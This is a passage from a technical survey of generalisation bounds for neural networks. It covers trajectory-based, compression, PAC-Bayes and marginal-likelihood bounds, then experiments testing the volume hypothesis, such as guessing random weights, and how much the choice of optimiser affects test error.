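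The largest experiment used GPT-2, with 124 million weights, trained from scratch on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Across grids for SGD, SGD with momentum and AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay), smoothed estimates of the sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlations with the gap. Under AdamW, the largest Hessian eigenvalue had a strong negative correlation with it. The estimates use the matrix $I-\eta H$ for all three optimisers, although it describes a step of plain GD, not momentum or AdamW. Tuci and colleagues leave the theory for adaptive optimisers to future work.

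Tan and colleagues' criticism applies here too. The step size appears explicitly in $I-\eta H$, so the sharpness dimension would change with the learning rate even if the network's Hessian did not. Tuci and colleagues report correlations obtained by varying one setting at a time, but do not compare their measure with the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

### Which models the bounds cover

Except for the theorem on a random draw from $\mu$, the trajectory bounds limit the generalisation gap of the worst model in the set. They therefore cover any late checkpoint an engineer keeps, but they cannot be smaller than the worst checkpoint's gap.

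Most of this theory does not cover early stopping. The stationary distribution and the pullback attractor describe the limit of infinitely long training, and the dimension is usually estimated only after a classifier has fitted every training label. A run that a patience rule halts at epoch 20 may still be far from that limit. The set-stability bound can cover the first $T$ steps of a run, but its guarantee weakens quickly as $T$ grows, as the convex calculation above shows.

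The dimension also leaves out the constants that determine how small $\varepsilon$ must be. That threshold was already hard to meet for a ball, and for a trajectory it depends on the covering numbers of a set that nobody can observe. An engineer with 50,000 examples therefore cannot tell from a dimension of 2, estimated from 5,000 iterates, whether $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$ is small enough.

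## The case that the optimiser matters little

Trajectory bounds account for the optimiser by measuring the weights it visits. Other researchers argue that a good bound can leave the optimiser out. They object that classical bounds treat all models in a class alike, even if one takes ten numbers to describe and another takes a million. A bound that favours simple models can be small for a simple model even when the class is enormous, whichever optimiser found the model.

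### A prior over models

The finite-class proof allows every model the same failure probability, $\delta/|H|$, but the shares need not be equal. Before seeing the data, choose a prior $P$, which gives every model $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with weights that add up to at most 1. Here $h$ stands for the function a network computes, since many weight vectors can compute the same one. Now allow model $h$ a failure probability of $\delta P(h)$. Hoeffding's inequality gives

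$$e^{-2n\varepsilon_h^2} = \delta P(h),$$

and the shares add up to at most $\delta$. Solving for $\varepsilon_h$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class satisfies

$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

Equal weights $P(h) = 1/|H|$ give back the finite-class bound. With unequal weights, the class can be countably infinite. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, stresses that the prior need not describe how the data arose or how training works. The bound still holds with a bad prior, but it is loose.

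A simple way to choose a prior is by description length. Under a fixed method of storing models as files, a model $h$ with a file of $C$ bits gets a weight $P(h)$ for which $\ln(1/P(h))$ is at most $C\ln 2 + 2\ln C$. Wilson's recipe is to train with any optimiser, measure the training error, compress the model and record the file size. The table shows the results for the Inception network with 1,649,402 weights, using 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$.

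| Compressed size of the trained model | $\ln(1/P(h))$ | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 125 bytes | 707 | 0.084 |
| 1,250 bytes | 6,950 | 0.26 |
| 12,500 bytes | 69,300 | 0.83 |
| 6.6 megabytes (no compression) | 36.6 million | 19.1 |

All four models belong to the same class, for which counting gave 19.1. The bound becomes vacuous at about 18 kilobytes.

Real networks can get below that limit. Wilson cites a result by Lotfi and others that bounds the test error of a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10 at 16.6 per cent. Zhang and Louis split such compression bounds into their terms and found that most of the bound's value came from the training error of the compressed network, which was large and grew with the sample size. The complexity term barely changed with sample size on either CIFAR-10 or MNIST. A bound can therefore be numerically tight without explaining why more data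 helps.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one model to a distribution $Q$ over models, which may depend on the data. The divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}$$

measures how far $Q$ has moved from the prior. For any function $\varphi$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi(h)] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\varphi(h)}\big].$$

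Take $\varphi(h) = \lambda(R(h)-\hat R_S(h))$ for some $\lambda>0$. For a fixed model and a loss between 0 and 1, the average of $e^{\varphi(h)}$ over samples is at most $e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}$. The prior doesn't depend on the sample, so this also holds after averaging over $P$. By Markov's inequality, $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\varphi(h)}]$ exceeds $e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Otherwise, for every $Q$ at once,

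$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[R(h)-\hat R_S(h)\big] \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{8n}.$$

With the best $\lambda$, the right-hand side becomes $\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(1/\delta))/(2n)}$. The best $\lambda$ depends on $Q$, so in practice one tries a list of values fixed in advance, which adds a small logarithmic term to the bound.

If $Q$ puts all its weight on one model $h$, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$. If $Q$ is the prior restricted to a set $C$, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(C))$, which can be much smaller. For a thousand models with prior weight $2^{-100}$ each, the divergence is 69.3 if $Q$ puts all its weight on one of them and 62.4 if $Q$ is the prior restricted to the whole set.

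### The probability that random weights fit the data

Valle-Pérez and Louis use the prior that a network's architecture supplies. Draw the weights at random, as at the start of training, and let $P(h)$ be the probability that the network computes $h$. Let $C(S)$ be the set of functions that label the whole training sample correctly. Its prior probability $P(C(S))$, the marginal likelihood, is the chance that a random network fits the data. The bound concerns a function drawn at random from the prior restricted to $C(S)$. In binary classification, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample and $1-\gamma$ over the draw, its error rate satisfies

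$$-\ln\big(1-R(h)\big) \;<\; \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(C(S))}+\ln n+\ln\frac1\delta+\ln\frac1\gamma}{n-1}.$$

With 10,000 examples and $\delta=\gamma=0.05$, the error is at most 9.7 per cent if random weights fit the data with probability $e^{-1000}$. If the architecture makes every labelling equally likely, that probability is $2^{-10{,}000}$ and the bound is 50 per cent, which is the expected error on random labels.

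$P(C(S))$ reflects the difficulty of a dataset because each example, added in turn, removes the random networks that get it wrong. It is therefore a product of $n$ factors, each the share of networks fitting the earlier examples that also get the next one right. As a result, the bound roughly averages the error of a typical fitting network over the whole learning curve. If that error falls as $n^{-1/2}$, the average is about twice the final value. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that when learning curves follow a power law, their bound is optimal up to a constant factor for large samples.

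A probability like $e^{-1000}$ is too small to measure by sampling. Valle-Pérez and Louis approximate it with a Gaussian process, the distribution that a random network's outputs approach as its layers become infinitely wide. They tested the bound on 19 architectures and five image datasets. It was non-vacuous and tracked differences between architectures, such as the type of pooling, and between datasets.

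Zhang and Louis found that the bound ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 in the right order, had about the right slope as the sample grew, and rose smoothly as they corrupted more labels. A standard PAC-Bayes measure computed on the trained weights gave nearly the same values for all three datasets. They also shuffled the pixels of MNIST images. Applying the same shuffle to every image leaves the task unchanged for a fully connected network but disrupts a convolutional one, which relies on neighbouring pixels. Shuffling each image independently destroys the signal. The ranges cover SGD and Adam, each with two stopping rules.

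| Network | Pixels | Test error | Marginal-likelihood bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | original | about 0.03 | 0.142 |
| Fully connected | one shared shuffle | about 0.03 | 0.142 |
| Fully connected | independent shuffles | 0.49 to 0.50 | 0.532 |
| ResNet-50 | original | 0.014 to 0.025 | 0.101 |
| ResNet-50 | one shared shuffle | 0.041 to 0.060 | 0.170 |
| ResNet-50 | independent shuffles | 0.44 to 0.46 | 0.504 |

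The bound can't represent feature learning, in which training reshapes a network's internal representations, because hidden layers don't adapt to the data in the Gaussian process approximation. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that feature learning can strongly affect how error falls with sample size on some datasets, and that finite networks can outperform infinitely wide ones. The bound also applies to a random function that fits the training data, and that function need not behave like the network an engineer has trained.

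### Soft preferences instead of small classes

Wilson builds a general argument on these bounds. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity penalise the size of the whole class, which suggests restricting it. He instead recommends a very flexible class with a soft preference for simple solutions. His simplest example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It fits simple data mostly with low-order terms, but it can fit pure noise. Wilson argues that harmless overfitting, double descent and the success of overparameterised models all follow from such preferences, and that none is unique to neural networks.

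Prior-weighted bounds also pass the random-label test that class-level bounds fail. Describing 50,000 random labels with ten possible values takes about 166,000 bits, so for almost every random labelling, any model that fits the labels has a file at least that long. The bound on its gap is then at least 1.07, above the measured 0.90. A network that fits the true labels may have a much shorter file, and so a smaller bound. Wilson reports a similar experiment with a Gaussian process that fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly even as the researchers altered more and more labels. Its test performance and marginal likelihood both declined steadily.

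Ebtekar and colleagues object that a soft preference prevents underfitting but guarantees little overfitting only if it suits the problem. Suppose a function on the numbers 0 to 18 sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule $f(x)=x$ fits, but so does a cubic (with arithmetic modulo 19) that sends 0 to 9. A prior can favour either, and we can describe any prior as a preference for simplicity by choosing a language in which the functions it favours have short descriptions. The bound holds for both priors, but we can't use the data to choose between them beforehand.

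Wilson goes further and argues that generalisation doesn't require the implicit bias of SGD, because parameter settings that fit the data and generalise occupy vastly more volume than those that fit the data but generalise poorly. Researchers have tested this claim, called the volume hypothesis, by removing the optimiser.

### Networks found by guessing

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, trained networks by a method they call guess and check, which draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and repeats this until the network classifies all the training examples correctly. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 2 to 32 training examples. Some weight settings of this network classify all the training examples correctly but misclassify 10,000 test examples. The guessed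 networks were nevertheless about as accurate on test data as networks trained with SGD, and more accurate than linear models.

The sample sizes are small because guessing takes a lot of computation. If the architecture made all labellings equally likely, fitting 32 examples would take about 4.3 billion guesses on average. For larger samples, Chiang and colleagues switched to gradient-free searches that improve an existing network. These also performed like SGD, but the researchers concede that such searches don't directly test the volume hypothesis.

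The comparison also grouped networks by training loss, after normalising the size of the weights. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this grouping, because most guessed networks have a high loss. Peleg and Hein (2024) identified a further problem in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 produce large outputs, so the loss is tiny as soon as the network classifies the training data correctly, and SGD almost stops while its margins are still small. They trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initialisation, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent test accuracy and guessing averaged 82.8 per cent. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while guessing was unaffected because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change its predictions.

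Peleg and Hein also found that running SGD from a guessed network almost always improved it. Wider networks did better with SGD but not with guessing, whereas deeper networks tended to do worse with both. At least for samples this small, the effect of width therefore comes from the optimiser and the effect of depth from the architecture.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, extended the comparison to 600 examples and ten classes. They used networks in which every weight is $+1$ or $-1$, with about 76,000 weights in the base model. A random walk changes a few weights at a time and steers away from accuracy levels it has already visited often. They calculated how many weight settings give each accuracy level from how strongly the walk must be steered to visit all levels equally. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the base model. "Typical"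 means the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training example. Full-batch and mini-batch training both used Adam.

| Dataset | Training examples | Typical fitting network | Full-batch training | Mini-batch training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
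| FashionMNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

In all three architectures, the advantage of gradient training over the typical network was smaller at 600 examples than at 30. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce. They use this to reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with that of Yang and others, who estimated volumes on larger samples and found that typical networks often matched or beat SGD.

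Between 300 and 600 examples, however, the advantage grew in four of the twelve comparisons. On MNIST, the typical base network made 1.7 times as many errors as the full-batch one at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600, although the gap in percentage points halved. Networks with binary weights may also behave differently from ordinary ones, as Pakman and colleagues note.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) suggests why more data should help. A network trained on all of MNIST is also a minimum of the loss on 1 per cent of MNIST, but training on that 1 per cent never finds it because the region around it is too small. Adding data makes such regions larger relative to those around other minima.

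### Why random fitting networks can generalise

The number of guesses also gives a bound on the error. Suppose the random networks are drawn before the data. A network with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ fits $n$ examples with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$, so the chance that any of the first $K$ networks has such an error rate and still fits the data is at most $Ke^{-\varepsilon n}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is therefore at most $(\ln K+\ln(1/\delta))/n$, apart from a small correction for not knowing $K$ in advance. Guessing takes about $1/P(C(S))$ attempts on average, so $\ln K$ is about $\ln(1/P(C(S)))$, the term in the marginal-likelihood bound. Pakman and colleagues trace this argument to Berchenko and to Buzaglo and others.

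We still need to show that $P(C(S))$ is large enough. Suppose each weight takes one of 256 values, the network has five layers of 512 units, and a network with ten units per layer would fit the labels. The large network computes the same function as the small one if ten units in each layer copy the small network and take no input from the other 502, and the output takes no input from those 502 either. This fixes about 25,600 of the 1.3 million weights and leaves the rest free. Random weights therefore fit with probability at least $256^{-25{,}600}$, so $\ln(1/P(C(S)))$ is at most about 142,000. With a million examples, the error of a random fitting network is at most about 13 per cent. A bound that counted every weight would be vacuous.

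With continuous weights, the probability of hitting exact values is zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solve this by showing that the small network still works after slight changes to its weights. If a network with $K_0$ layers of width $W_0$ explains the data, a random fitting network with $K$ layers of width $W$ has an error of order

$$\frac{W_0K_0\,WK}{n},$$

up to logarithms. The rate adapts to the smallest network that explains the data, even though the learner knows nothing about it.

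Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to corrupt some labels, which the random network must then fit. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of labels is wrong, their bound for large samples is of order $W\epsilon$. Ignoring constants, at width 512 the bound is informative only when fewer than about one label in 512 is wrong. It therefore doesn't explain networks that fit heavily corrupted data and still generalise reasonably well.

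### What the optimiser still changes

Whether most models that fit the training data generalise depends on the architecture and the dataset. The experimental results are mixed, and the answer can't be yes for every learning problem, since in some convex problems every near-minimiser of the training loss fails to generalise. Whether theory can predict which of two training recipes will do better is a separate question. Even if nearly all networks that fit the data had a test error below 5 per cent, an engineer would still care whether a recipe gave 2 or 4 per cent.

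Controlled comparisons do find differences in test accuracy between training recipes. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, changing only the scale of SGD's initial weights raised test accuracy by 12.7 points. Pakman and colleagues tested 18 combinations of dataset, architecture and sample size, and full-batch training beat mini-batch training in 16 of them, with a median difference of about 2.4 points. The largest difference was 9 points, but individual runs varied by about as much. On FashionMNIST with 600 examples, all three differences were under 1.5 points and well within that variation.

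Larger samples narrow the differences but do not remove them. In the shuffled-pixel study by Zhang and Louis, ResNet-50's test error on the original images ranged from 1.4 to 2.5 per cent, depending on the optimiser and stopping rule. The gap is only about one percentage point, but the worst combination made nearly 80 per cent more errors than the best. For the fully connected network, the combinations had nearly equal test error. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports a similar pattern for VGG13, an image classifier, trained with 11 gradient methods and two other optimisers. All 13 generalised far better than a linear model, but they still differed.

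The marginal-likelihood bound for ResNet-50 is 0.101 under every recipe, four times the worst test error and seven times the best. It correctly predicts that all the recipes will work but can't rank them. Zhang and Louis count this insensitivity as a strength, because the bound, unlike path norms, doesn't swing with harmless changes, and as a limitation, because it can't show how training procedures affect generalisation. A bound based on the compressed size of the trained model could in principle rank recipes, since each recipe produces its own file. But it would have to track differences of about a percentage point, and in Zhang and Louis's tests its complexity term barely responded even to the size of the training set.
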